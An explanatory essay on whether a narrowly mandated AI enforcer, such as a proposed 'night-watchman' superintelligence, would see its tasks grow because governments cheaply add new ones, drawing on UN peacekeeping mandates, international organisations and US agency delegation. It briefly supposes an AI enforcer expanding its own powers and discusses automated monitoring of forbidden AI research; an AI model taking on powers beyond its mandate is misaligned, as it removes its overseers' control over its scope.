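# Low marginal cost of new tasks and the expansion of AI enforcers

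## What is the argument, and what kind of enforcer is it about?

An enforcer is a body that detects breaches of rules and acts on them, such as a police force, a customs service, or a nuclear inspectorate that can order a plant to shut. In an AI enforcer, AI systems do most of the detecting, judging and acting. Several writers on the risks of advanced AI have proposed an AI enforcer with a narrow mandate, meaning a short, closed list of permitted tasks. It would stop a few catastrophic acts, such as the release of an engineered virus or the construction of an unsafe rival AI, and leave everything else to people and their governments.

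Even if an AI enforcer kept to a short list of tasks, the list might not stay short. Growth in a body's tasks beyond those its founders gave it is usually called mission creep. The argument from low cost is that people would cause this growth, whereas a common worry about powerful AI is that it would take on new tasks by its own choice. An enforcer answers to a principal, meaning whoever may give it tasks, such as a legislature, a government or a group of states. The principal will own a system that already works and may find that one more task costs next to nothing, so on this view it keeps adding to the list.

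### Proposals for an enforcer with a short list

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and could control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Bostrom suggested that the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions to guarantee security or carry out some other minimal tasks of government. A singleton has, by definition, enormous power over its domain, so this one would do little only because its instructions give it few tasks.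 The argument from low marginal cost depends on this gap between the enforcer's power and its tasks, since an enforcer with no spare capacity could not take on extra work, even work that required little effort.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a fuller case for enforcement on that scale. Its hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they have ever been. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Punishment would not deter the few people in any large population who would use such a recipe whatever happened to them, so states would have to catch each attempt while it was being prepared. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which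 everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The Panopticon is only partly an AI enforcer, because the AI detects suspicious activity but people still judge and act on it.

Bostrom argues only for a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority of the population strongly disapproves of, and he notes that this need not extend to making states cooperate on a host of other issues. His cost estimate, however, counts much broader uses. He estimates that at about US$140 per person per year, the system would plausibly save money overall even if one ignored the catastrophes it averted, because it would be so useful for regular law enforcement. The system is therefore justified by the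 threat of mass destruction but funded by savings on ordinary crime, so a government that bought it for the first purpose would have a reason to use it for the second from the start. Bostrom does not present this as a problem with the system's mandate, although he does warn that such a system could serve despots. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its capacity idle until a threat appears, which would make it cheap to add other tasks.

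*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post by an AI alignment researcher, proposes a fully automated version using artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the night-watchman state, popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. The post describes a scenario in which the United States and China are racing toward ASI and could go to war, and proposes that the leading powers build one system to keep the peace. It would stop countries from invading one another, prevent large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that was not aligned to it. Nation-states would still handle one-off murders and other small-scale crimes.

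Even in the founding text, though, the night watchman's tasks go well beyond stopping invasions and viruses. It would also block premature claims to outer space, prevent AI-backed authoritarianism from becoming permanent, and prevent underhanded tactics, such as extortion, in negotiations between states. Each addition has a sensible rationale, and none seems to need much new machinery, since a system that can spot a hidden bioweapons plot can presumably spot blackmail too. One author, thinking for about a week with no voters or lobbyists to please, went from preventing war to policing how states negotiate. This proves nothing about governments, but it illustrates how a list grows when each new item seems to take little extra work.

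*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to space. It would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a nightwatchman ASI. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in whatever colony the probe founded and enforce a universal code there, which would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Each colony would have its own nightwatchman because news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. In the sketch, enforcing private contracts is optional and collecting taxes is a "maybe". If everyone voted for a new prohibition, the nightwatchmen in every star system would enforce it too.

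Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Such a guarantee would ensure that the machine obeys the code but would not limit how long the code becomes. Forethought thinks a code that is too expansive and too hard to update could close off moral and social progress, while rogue actors would get around one that is too minimal or rewrite one that is too easy to update. Some growth in the code may therefore be desirable, so the argument from low marginal cost is mainly a prediction that the code will grow and only secondarily an objection to that growth.

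Proposals for limiting AI in the nearer term leave enforcement to states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, monitor those above $10^{22}$, and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. Member states, not AI systems, would enforce these rules through sanctions, and could also disrupt a forbidden project.

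AI can help check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to tell whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. Several are automated: AI review of an organisation's code, classifiers that read what users ask AI models and what the models answer, and classifiers that infer what kind of work a chip is running from its power draw and memory traffic. Scher thinks automated methods are the best way to watch organisations that have declared themselves, with human reviewers stepping in only when needed. Checking compliance is separate from enforcing it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deliberately covers only checking. In a hybrid regime, where AI detects violations and states act on them, the argument from low cost applies to the detection.

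Scher and colleagues want the research limits in their draft treaty to be as narrow as possible, yet they expect that the limits "may eventually expand" to other approaches to AI if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Much of the pressure to expand comes from the technology. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year, so the clusters of chips worth monitoring shrink at the same rate. Their draft lets owners keep up to 16 top-end chips (Nvidia's H100 or the equivalent) outside monitored sites. At a threefold yearly fall, an equally strict allowance would drop below a single chip within three years, since 16 divided by 27 is about 0.6. This is one reason why the draft restricts research as well as chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level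 at which a policy stops working because the necessary computation has fallen too far. An enforcer that has to keep up with such a trend takes on new duties to serve its old purpose, whatever the duties cost, so its growth would not be evidence for the argument from low cost.

### Who does the adding

Demand-driven creep is mission creep that happens because principals assign more tasks. Supply-driven creep happens because the body seeks them, for instance by lobbying for a new power or by reading its existing rules generously. Real cases often mix the two. An agency may draft a bill that a minister later presents as the government's idea, and researchers who study UN peacekeeping mandates have to separate similar mixtures. A rough test is whether the body would have received the task without seeking it.

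Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, bears mostly on the supply side. So does Bostrom's remark in the 2005 note that a singleton need not micromanage, expand its own powers, or have the other habits people associate with large human bureaucracies, though some possible singletons would. A commenter on the night-watchman post raises a similar hope, that an AI could be a more impartial world policeman than the United States because it would not use its surveillance for other purposes. Even if that hope came true in full, and the enforcer never lobbied or stretched a rule, it would still carry out whatever its principal properly added to the list.

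A perfectly obedient enforcer might even be easier to load with tasks than a human one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how human security services can check governments because individual officers and whole organisations can refuse certain orders. Automation weakens that check. So a design that removes supply-driven creep may also remove one of the checks on demand-driven creep, though how often human agencies actually refuse orders is an empirical question.

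*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), from a neighbouring field, clearly describes the demand-driven kind. It concerns an identity system for AI agents in China, in which a tracing authority can uncover who is behind an anonymous agent. The authority starts with power to trace serious crime, but its work may spread over time to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance, even if the tracing software works correctly. Requiring legal process helps only while the range of admissible legal instruments stays narrow, because if the law expands, tracing expands with it. The paper concludes that this is a governance risk that no change to the protocol can remove.

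### The argument in four steps

With the enforcer's own ambitions out of the picture, the argument runs like this:

1. Principals assign new tasks to bodies that already work.
2. They assign more of these tasks when an added task costs less.
3. An added task costs a general-purpose AI enforcer almost nothing.
4. Therefore the mandate of a general-purpose AI enforcer will grow, even if the AI itself wants nothing.

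Step 3 depends heavily on the enforcer being general-purpose. A speed camera only measures speed, so its owner would have to buy something else to check passports. A general-purpose model can work from a description of a new offence in ordinary language, so a model that screens orders for synthetic DNA could, in principle, also screen tax returns.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about governments, and step 3 is a claim about technology. Any of them could be false while the others hold. The argument is also weak because "cost" has to mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3. An engineer who calls a new rule nearly free is counting computation and perhaps a few days of work. A minister deciding whether to add the rule also has to consider the fight in parliament, the people the system wrongly accuses, and the anger of states that signed up to a shorter list. If those costs dominate, governments may respond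 to cost as step 2 claims and still not add to the list, because step 3 covers only a small part of the total.

The argument also assumes that the principal can change the list fairly easily. In the night-watchman post, changing the enforcer's duties would require a consensus of the world's major powers, so any one of them could presumably block a change. In Forethought's example, everyone votes on adding a prohibition. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence instead limits the number of parties that must agree to a change, to keep the treaty flexible. The argument is therefore strongest for an enforcer that answers to a single government or a small council. Even then, "will grow" in step 4 is too strong. The premises, if all true, support only a tendency to grow, which a strict enough amendment rule could hold in check for a long time.

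A brief search of the web and of preprints found no published text that makes all four steps about an AI enforcer, though a longer search might find one. Forethought comes nearest, with a powerful AI, a short code and a vote that lengthens the code, but it treats additions as part of the design and does not discuss their cost. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes to AI a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, but this is about watching more people for the same money, not adding a new offence to the list. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) predicts that market dynamics will push "inexorably" towards more governance by AI because it is cost-effective. This links cost to spread, but the spread is from human decision-makers to machines. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become enforcers of law and argues that their superhuman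 capacity to enforce will both strengthen and undermine rule-of-law institutions. The first two steps have to be drawn from studies of agencies and international organisations, and the cost of a task from ordinary economics.

### What "cheap" has to mean

A fixed cost is a cost that someone pays once to have the body at all, whatever the number of its tasks. For an AI enforcer it would include sensors, data links, secure computing and the means to intervene. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more unit, and the unit that matters here is a task. (Discussions of AI more often count the cost of one more query or one more case, which can be tiny while a new task is still expensive to define and test.) Economies of scope exist when one body performs several tasks more cheaply than separate bodies would. Write $C(A)$ for the cost of a body that performs only task A, and $C(A,B)$ for the cost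 of one that performs both A and B. The condition is then

$$C(A,B) < C(A) + C(B)$$

and if the sign points the other way there are diseconomies of scope.

Suppose task A is watching for work on biological weapons and task B is watching for illegal AI training. The infrastructure costs 100, task A adds 10 and task B adds 5. A body for weapons alone costs 110 and a body for AI training alone costs 105, so the two cost 215 together. One body that does both costs 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. The economies of scope are 215 − 115 = 100, because a single body buys the infrastructure only once. The marginal cost of giving task B to the weapons body is 115 − 110 = 5.

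Now suppose that any agency can use the same sensors and AI model for free. The weapons body costs 10, the training body costs 5, and a single body that does both costs 15. The marginal cost of task B is still 5, but there are no longer economies of scope, because the single body costs as much as the two separate ones combined.

The difference is easier to see after moving one term of the inequality across:

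$$C(A,B) - C(A) < C(B)$$

The left side is the marginal cost of B for the body that already does A, and the right side is what a newcomer would pay to do B from scratch. Economies of scope therefore compare two providers, while low marginal cost describes only one. If a task is cheap for every possible provider, its low cost gives a principal no reason to assign it to the existing enforcer. We would then expect machines to enforce more rules overall, perhaps through dozens of small systems with one task each. Step 4 is about the mandate of one particular enforcer, so to reach it the argument needs economies of scope or some other reason to prefer the existing enforcer, such as the good record that step 1 appeals to.

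The proposals differ a good deal on this point. Many AI companies already run classifiers over their customers' requests, and Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the prohibited uses, so the task looks easy for many providers to take on. But he expects great difficulty in proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive. An inspectorate that already had access to the data centres and the trust of rival states would presumably have overcome much of that difficulty, while a newcomer would face all of it, so economies of scope may still favour the existing inspectorate.

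In the night-watchman schemes, no new system could take on a task that needs power comparable to the enforcer's, because the enforcer's duties include stopping rivals. A principal who wanted such a task done would have to give it to the existing enforcer, even if the marginal cost were high. The 2025 post does mention an alternative design with several AI systems, each with its own goal. One guards against biological threats, another prevents the deployment of unsafe AI, and another negotiates between countries to prevent war. That design would give up some economies of scope to keep each system's list of tasks short.

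## Who adds the tasks: the body itself or the governments it answers to?

UN peacekeeping allows an unusually direct test of step 1, the claim that principals assign new tasks to bodies that already work, because the body and its principal both write down what they want before a mission begins. The body is the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, which plans and runs the missions. Its principal is the Security Council, a group of fifteen states that decides what the missions must do.

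Peacekeeping mandates have also grown a great deal. Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021), in *Decorating the "Christmas Tree"*, contrast the UN force in Cyprus, which had two main tasks described in a single paragraph, with the recent mission in the Central African Republic, whose mandate is fourteen pages long. In UN jargon, the long kind is a "Christmas tree" mandate, because each party to the negotiations hangs its own ornament on it. People who study the UN disagree about who adds most of the tasks.

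### How the Council writes a mandate

Before it sets up a mission, the Council normally asks the Secretariat for a report. The UN's Department of Peace Operations sends a team to the region and recommends the mission's size and tasks, and the Secretary-General passes the recommendations to the Council. A member state, which diplomats call the penholder, then drafts the resolution. For most missions the penholder is France, the United Kingdom or the United States. These three usually negotiate among themselves first, then with China and Russia, and finally with the ten elected members. The Council can ignore the Secretariat's report. By one account that Oksamytna and Lundgren cite, the United States largely did so during planning for the South Sudan mission.

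The Security Council decides the tasks of peacekeeping missions but not their budgets. Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset* that committees of the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, set the budgets. A Council member can therefore win approval for a new task and leave diplomats on those committees to settle the cost.

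### What the Secretariat proposed and what the Council changed

Oksamytna and Lundgren compared the tasks that the Secretariat recommended with the tasks in the Council's resolutions for nineteen missions that the Council launched between 1998 and 2014. They started in 1998 because the Council has spelled out every task in its resolutions since then, whereas in the UN's early days it left that job to the Secretariat.

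The Secretariat recommended 238 tasks. The Council accepted 212 of them (89 percent), dropped 26, and added 24 that the Secretariat had not recommended, so the nineteen missions started work with 236 tasks in total. Because the Council dropped about as many tasks as it added, these totals fit neither the view that UN officials try to expand their own role and governments restrain them, nor the view that governments pile work on reluctant officials.

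Seven of the tasks the Council added, or about 29 percent, had never appeared in an earlier mandate. The Council was warier of tasks new to peacekeeping when the Secretariat proposed them. It rejected six of 26, or 23 percent, about twice its rejection rate for recommended tasks overall. Oksamytna and Lundgren infer that the Council does not object to growth as long as it can steer it, and they see the Council as the main body responsible for the present form of peacekeeping. They also want it to stop letting the Secretariat take the blame.

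The same figures could also mean that the Secretariat itself adds most of the tasks. Nine in ten of the tasks in the final mandates began as Secretariat proposals. The Secretariat also introduced twenty tasks that no earlier mission had had, while the Council introduced seven. Mandates grew longer over the period, and so did the lists of tasks in the Secretariat's reports, which typically recommended between five and ten tasks until the early 2000s and between twelve and twenty from the Liberia mission of 2003 onwards. In 2015 a high-level panel on peace operations blamed the Secretary-General's own reports for large, formulaic mandates.

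The value of the 212 accepted proposals as evidence depends on why officials made them. Officials may have wanted the tasks, or they may have guessed what the Council wanted and proposed that. Council members can also press officials privately before a report comes out. Oksamytna and Lundgren accept this and claim to measure only the preferences that each side was willing to state publicly. They do have some evidence that officials were not just guessing what the Council wanted. For instance, the Secretariat kept recommending support for early economic and social recovery after wars, although the Council rejected it in four of nine cases.

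Only the 24 additions, which the Secretariat had not recommended, are clearly demand-driven. They make up about a tenth of the final total. The actual demand-driven share is at least that high, since the Council would surely have assigned some of the other tasks unprompted, but nobody can say how many.

The additions do show which tasks governments choose on their own initiative. The Council added the protection of civilians, the protection of women, and the safety and return of refugees twice each. All of these may require troops to use force, and some UN officials resented the trend. A former head of peacekeeping objected that his troops were not a SWAT team for the world's bad neighbourhoods. Here the governments were more willing than the body itself to add coercive work, the kind an AI enforcer would do.

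### Who pays, and who drops tasks

Oksamytna and Lundgren's comparison of the two most active penholders suggests that cost may matter, as step 2 claims, though they did not measure the cost of individual tasks. The United States, which paid 27.89 percent of the peacekeeping bill, was more likely to drop a recommended task than France, which paid 5.61 percent, and less likely to add one of its own. At those rates, a task that added $10 million to a mission's budget would have cost the United States about $2.8 million and France about $0.6 million.

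Two countries are too few to show that money explains the pattern, because they differ in far more than their share of the bill. They drafted mandates for different wars, which may have called for different lists of tasks, and American attitudes to the UN vary from one administration to the next. Any of these differences would explain the pattern as well as money does. The other penholders also fit a simple cost explanation badly. All of them paid less than the United States, yet they mostly left the Secretariat's list unchanged.

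The Council dropped 12 percent of the peacebuilding tasks that the Secretariat recommended, against 6 percent of the peacekeeping tasks, and it seldom added peacebuilding tasks itself. Peacekeeping tasks, in this narrow sense, preserve an existing peace, for example by watching a ceasefire. Peacebuilding tasks try to improve the conditions for lasting peace, for example by reforming the courts, and can keep the UN in a country for years. Oksamytna and Lundgren think that cost partly explains why the Council was less willing to assign peacebuilding tasks. But the Council still accepted 88 percent of the peacebuilding tasks recommended to it, despite their expense, and their share of all tasks rose from 41 percent in the 1990s to 52 percent in the 2010s. If high cost deterred the Council, the effect was weak.

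The Council dropped 14 percent of the recommended peacemaking tasks, which use mediation and good offices (diplomacy by a neutral party) to bring enemies to an agreement. Mediation needs few people, but it can oblige the UN to deal with leaders who have bad human rights records. This suggests that governments sometimes refuse an inexpensive task because it is politically awkward, though the evidence is weak because the Council dropped only about three such tasks.

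### Tasks added to a mission already at work

Oksamytna and Lundgren could study only the first mandate of each mission, because later Secretariat reports do not make clear whether a task missing from them should end or continue. Their figures show task lists growing longer from one mission to the next, but measuring mission creep in the strict sense requires data on missions already in the field.

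Hellmüller, Tan and Bara (2023) provide such data in *What is in a Mandate?*, which tracks 113 UN peace missions year by year from 1991 to 2020. More than 60 percent had no change of mandate after their first year. They find this unsurprising, since a change needs the Council's approval. At the other extreme, the Council gave its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo new tasks in seven of the mission's eleven years. Over half of the 113 were political missions or envoys rather than troop deployments, so the share of unchanged mandates may be lower among the large operations that people usually mean when they complain about "Christmas tree" mandates. Still, most of these missions gained no new tasks once they were running, which is a problem for step 1 if it is meant to describe the normal case.

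The UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS), which the Council created in 2011, became the standard example of the opposite. *Is Christmas Really Over?*, by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, recounts how Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 28 March 2018 that UNMISS could not possibly carry out its 209 mandated tasks. He declared that "Christmas is over" and called for an end to "mandate inflation". By the end of the year, 151 countries had endorsed a declaration of shared commitments on peacekeeping. But when Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands circulated a draft resolution on how the Council should write mandates, some permanent members were reluctant to accept common rules, and the draft stalled.

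Guterres's figure of 209 tasks for UNMISS shows how detailed the mission's instructions had become, but it is a poor measure of how many separate jobs the mission had. Oksamytna and Lundgren's 238 recommended tasks cover nineteen missions, including UNMISS, or about a dozen each. They defined tasks much more broadly, counting all the provisions for protecting civilians, for instance, as one task with two variants.

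A purely supply-driven account cannot explain this case, because the head of the body publicly asked for less work and governments declined to promise it. A commentary in The Global Observatory suggests why the Council keeps long lists of tasks in its mandates. Members may include a task they do not expect a mission to carry out, so that commanders have the authority to act if they need it. A task is also hard to restore once removed. And if diplomats negotiated each item separately instead of copying a standard package, governments hostile to human rights work could oppose the tasks one by one.

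If that is right, a listed task uses few resources until somebody performs it, and an overstretched mission leaves many tasks undone. This is partly why the Council can add tasks freely. An AI enforcer with spare capacity would be more likely to carry out every task, so its principal could not add one expecting it to go mostly undone.

### Did the lists shrink when money ran short?

A UN-wide financial crisis has since tested this. UNMISS cut its troops, civilian staff and operating funds, and by April 2026 it had 8,989 soldiers out of an authorised 17,000. Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026) describes the negotiations over renewing the mandate that month. The United States, as penholder, said it would not support a mandate that kept things as they were. Its first draft removed the whole section on helping to carry out South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement,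 allowed only "limited" good offices in its place, and lowered the troop ceiling to 7,000.

Most of the other members proposed restoring the tasks they cared about. The European Union members and their allies secured a duty for the mission to monitor and report on legal and security reforms, the constitutional process, the census and transitional justice. They also restored the mission's advisers on the protection of women and children. The draft's "limited" good offices became "targeted" ones, which still left several members dissatisfied. The Council adopted the text on 30 April by thirteen votes, with China and Russia abstaining. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2820* (2026) sets a ceiling of 12,500 troops and keeps all four of the mission's areas of work: protecting civilians, helping aid get through, supporting the peace process, and reporting on human rights.

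The largest loss was technical help with elections. UNMISS now only monitors and reports on the preparations. The African members had argued that South Sudan still relied on the mission's institutional memory and technical capacity to hold credible polls. Their argument closely resembles the reasoning behind step 1, in which a task naturally goes to a body that already has the skill. But the American view prevailed, which was that the country's leaders lacked the political will to organise elections.

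The list therefore shrank, but much less than the mission had. Reporting on human rights is still one of the four areas, although the cuts had already severely limited that work. It is also unclear whether the shortage caused the trimming. According to The Radio Community's *UN renews UNMISS mandate as South Sudan seeks role change*, the United States argued that UNMISS had expanded beyond its core priorities. The Council tied any later adjustment of the tasks to security on the ground and the government's cooperation, and did not mention the budget. France, Greece and Latvia publicly supported a more streamlined mandate but had pressed to restore parts of the old one during the negotiations, which suggests that governments can sincerely want a shorter list and still defend the individual tasks on it.

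The problem extends beyond peacekeeping. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) estimates that the organisation's main organs have issued more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946, though many must be out of date, so the total is not a count of current tasks. The UN has tried to streamline its mandates since 1954. A review that began in 2006 examined them one by one and became unmanageable, and the report says that the problems of that time, including the gap between mandates and resources, have worsened. People's Daily Online's *UN chief presents proposals for review of mandate implementation* (2025) quotes Guterres as saying that 85 percent of active mandates contain no instructions for review or termination.

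The report calls mandates "the property and responsibility of Member States". This is legally correct, but it also suits the officials who wrote the report, because the Secretariat has itself proposed many peacekeeping tasks. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution meant to improve how states create, carry out and review mandates. Global Issues' *UN80* (2026) gives the vote as 168 to 4. The resolution changes procedures, and states that voted for it may still disagree about which mandates to retire.

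### Organisations founded for a single purpose

Peacekeeping missions are temporary, and Oksamytna and Lundgren suggest that this lets the Council experiment, because a new task has less lasting effect than it would in a permanent department. A narrow AI enforcer would be more like a standing organisation with one purpose. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, studied 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010 and distinguished two types. A task-specific organisation, such as the International Whaling Commission, has a narrow range of policies and a founding contract that spells out its purpose in some detail. A general-purpose organisation, such as the European Union, has an open-ended contract among peoples who feel they have something in common. Article 352 of the EU's treaty lets the Union take up a problem the treaty did not foresee if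 the member governments agree unanimously and the European Parliament consents.

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019) reports regressions on 3,203 yearly observations of organisations' policy scope, scored from 1 to 25. Scope grew more where the contract was open-ended and where members shared more culture, geography and political institutions. The contract measure is multiplied by the organisation's age, and the main models also control for the passing of time, so the contract result is best read as a difference in speed, with organisations widening faster under open-ended contracts than under specific ones. The wealth of the members and the dominance of a single power had no reliable effect. The contract result is less secure than the one for shared community, because it lost statistical significance in a model that treated scope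 as a simple count and included both factors.

These findings count against the idea that any working organisation steadily collects tasks, since bodies with a tightly specified purpose tended to stay narrower. But the wording of their contracts may not be the cause. Hooghe and colleagues argue that states with little in common choose specific contracts because they do not want to share open-ended rule with one another. Such states would probably resist new tasks whatever the founding text said. An enforcer that rival great powers set up together would resemble a task-specific organisation, and its list of tasks might stay short for the same reason.

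Formal scope can also miss what an organisation does from day to day. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026), a working paper, uses 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 to track the work they recruited people to do. Liu compares organisations before and after climate change rose to prominence with the Paris process, and artificial intelligence with the release of ChatGPT. Organisations without a founding role in these fields moved into them only when their most powerful member state treated the issue as a priority, and retreated when that state lost interest. Organisations that the United States dominates did less on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

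Liu also interviewed fourteen staff members with experience of eleven organisations. They mostly traced the expansions to senior officials who anticipated what the leading state wanted and did not wait for orders. Sometimes the officials went too far. In 2023 a senior US Treasury official, from an administration that favoured cooperation on climate, told the International Monetary Fund that its staff should not be the experts on climate issues. Fourteen interviews is a small sample, and job advertisements show what an organisation plans rather than what it achieves. Still, the pattern would explain why the UN's 212 accepted tasks are so hard to divide between the two sides, since officials may start the expansions while the principal's priorities determine which ones succeed.

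The officials in Liu's account expand their work because their budgets, careers and chances to do something important depend on keeping a powerful state's attention. Even if an AI enforcer had no such interests, the people running it for the principal would still have budgets and careers, and they could propose new tasks much as the Secretariat does.

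## Why extend an existing body, and why does it sometimes refuse?

A legislature can create a new body for a new task or give the task to an existing one. The US Congress usually chooses an existing body. *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, a 2016 law review article by Lee, cites a study in which nearly 80 percent of Congress's delegations to agencies between 1947 and 1992 went to existing ones. The figure fits step 1 of the argument from low cost, though it does not show that Congress picked agencies with good records. Scholars have several explanations for this preference, some of them unrelated to saving money.

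### Avoiding the cost of a second body

The most obvious explanation is fixed cost. A new agency needs offices, equipment, managers and trained staff before it can do anything. Lee calls the money a government wastes by paying for such things twice "duplicative costs". In the earlier example of the weapons body and the AI training body, the duplicative costs are the 100 that the second body would spend on its own infrastructure.

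Economists who study bureaus with several products conclude that the principal should combine services in one bureau when there are economies of scope and keep them apart when there are diseconomies. But if a bureau's officials gain from a larger operation, they will want more services whether or not the combination saves money, so a legislature that cares about efficiency will have to reject some of the additions. On this account, the low cost of a task matters more to the principal than to the bureau, which makes it mainly a cause of demand-driven creep.

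In November 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt extended the use of Social Security numbers, citing economy and orderly administration. The Social Security Board had begun issuing the numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings, which determined their pensions. Roosevelt's Executive Order 9397 told any federal agency that wanted a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals to use Social Security numbers instead of creating its own. It also required the Board to issue numbers to people who needed one and did not have one.

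Agencies made little use of the order for nearly two decades. The number spread in the 1960s, as they moved their records onto computers. The Civil Service Commission adopted it for federal employees in 1961, and the Internal Revenue Service began using it for taxpayers the next year. Agencies could have adopted the number cheaply all along but did so only when they had a pressing use for it, which suggests that low cost permits growth more than it causes it. In 2008 President George W. Bush amended the order so that agencies could use Social Security numbers but no longer had to. By then, so many institutions relied on the numbers that they were valuable to identity thieves.

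Senators gave a similar reason in 1977 for having the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, help enforce what became the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The act bans companies that issue securities in the United States from bribing foreign officials, and the SEC already had experience of foreign investigations. The senators argued in their report that if the Justice Department had sole responsibility, it would have to duplicate the SEC's investigative capability at greater cost. They also considered that the SEC could seek court injunctions and was more independent of the president. Congress gave the SEC the civil cases and the Justice Department the criminal ones. According to Lee, the SEC was concerned that the law's aims did not fit its mission. It has since enforced the law so vigorously that some legal scholars complain, so an agency's initial reluctance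 may not last.

### What a good record tells the principal

A principal may also give an existing body a new task because its record is evidence of how it would handle that task. Glazer and Proost (2008), in *Obtaining Information by Diversifying Projects, Or Why Specialization is Inefficient*, model a principal who does not know whether an agency is good or bad. The agency could carry out two projects, M and N. The principal can judge the results of M at once, but those of N only after a long delay. Good agencies are more likely than bad ones to succeed at both, so the principal can try the agency on M and approve N only if M goes well.

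Suppose the principal thinks the agency is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good agency succeeds at any project 90 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent. Before any results come in, the chance of success on N is 60 percent. If M succeeds, the probability that the agency is good rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

and the chance of success on N rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 75 percent. If M fails, the chance on N drops to 37.5 percent, and the principal may prefer to leave N undone.

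Glazer and Proost conclude that it can make sense to give one agency several kinds of work even if specialised agencies would do each kind more efficiently. A task may be worth doing at a loss for the information it produces. The agency's record can also show what it cares about, such as whether it worries enough about environmental damage.

This is a rational basis for step 1 whatever the added task costs. It requires that skill at one task go along with skill at another, and that the principal be able to judge at least one of them quickly. Governments still set up narrow bodies. Glazer and Proost report that in 2002 the United States had 35,052 special district governments, local bodies that provide services such as water or fire protection, and that 91 percent of them performed a single function.

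### Why politicians get less from weak bureaucracies

*Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) models what politicians get when they delegate to officials who are bad at carrying out policy. Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, uses a closely related model to analyze when the US Congress will pass a new law.

Policy in the chapter's model is a point on a line, which might run from lax to strict. The legislature, the president and the official in charge each have a preferred point. The legislature proposes a law that sets an upper and a lower limit on policy, the president accepts or vetoes it, and the official then aims at some point. The result misses that point by a random error of up to $\Omega$ in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones, so a larger $\Omega$ means a less capable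 official. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the result and the player's preferred point. For a player who prefers $x$, when the official aims at $a$, the expected loss is

$$(x-a)^2 + \frac{\Omega^2}{6}$$

The second term is a loss of efficiency, which remains even when the official aims perfectly. Suppose existing policy lies one unit from the point the legislature prefers, so that doing nothing costs it 1. If the official aims exactly where the legislature wants, a new law has an expected cost of about 0.17 when $\Omega$ is 1, but 1.5 when $\Omega$ is 3. The legislature would pass the law with the capable official and keep the old policy with the incapable one. (The full model also allows for the president or the legislature to shift the result afterwards, which this example ignores.)

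Politicians also get less compliance from an error-prone official. They see only where policy landed, not where the official aimed, and they may catch and punish the official if it landed outside the law's limits. Suppose the official would like a laxer policy than the law allows. If a precise official drifts a little towards that preference, the risk of punishment rises sharply, so the threat works. An error-prone official may land outside the limits while trying to obey, or inside them while trying not to, so a little drift changes the risk much less and the official has less reason to obey. When the expected penalty is small, the furthest a law can move the official from their preferred policy is inversely proportional to $\Omega$, so doubling the errors halves that distance. Politicians then have to write looser laws, which are worth less to them.

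The loss of compliance remains even when politicians amend a programme that the same official already runs. The loss of efficiency cancels out, because the errors are just as large under the old rules as under the new ones. Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians should want capable officials even when they dislike those officials' views. They contrast this with the historian and political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that agencies with a reputation for competence gain the freedom to start programmes without the legislature's explicit approval. Carpenter's mechanism would produce supply-driven creep. In Huber and McCarty's model, politicians pass more laws because capable officials will follow them, which would produce demand-driven creep.

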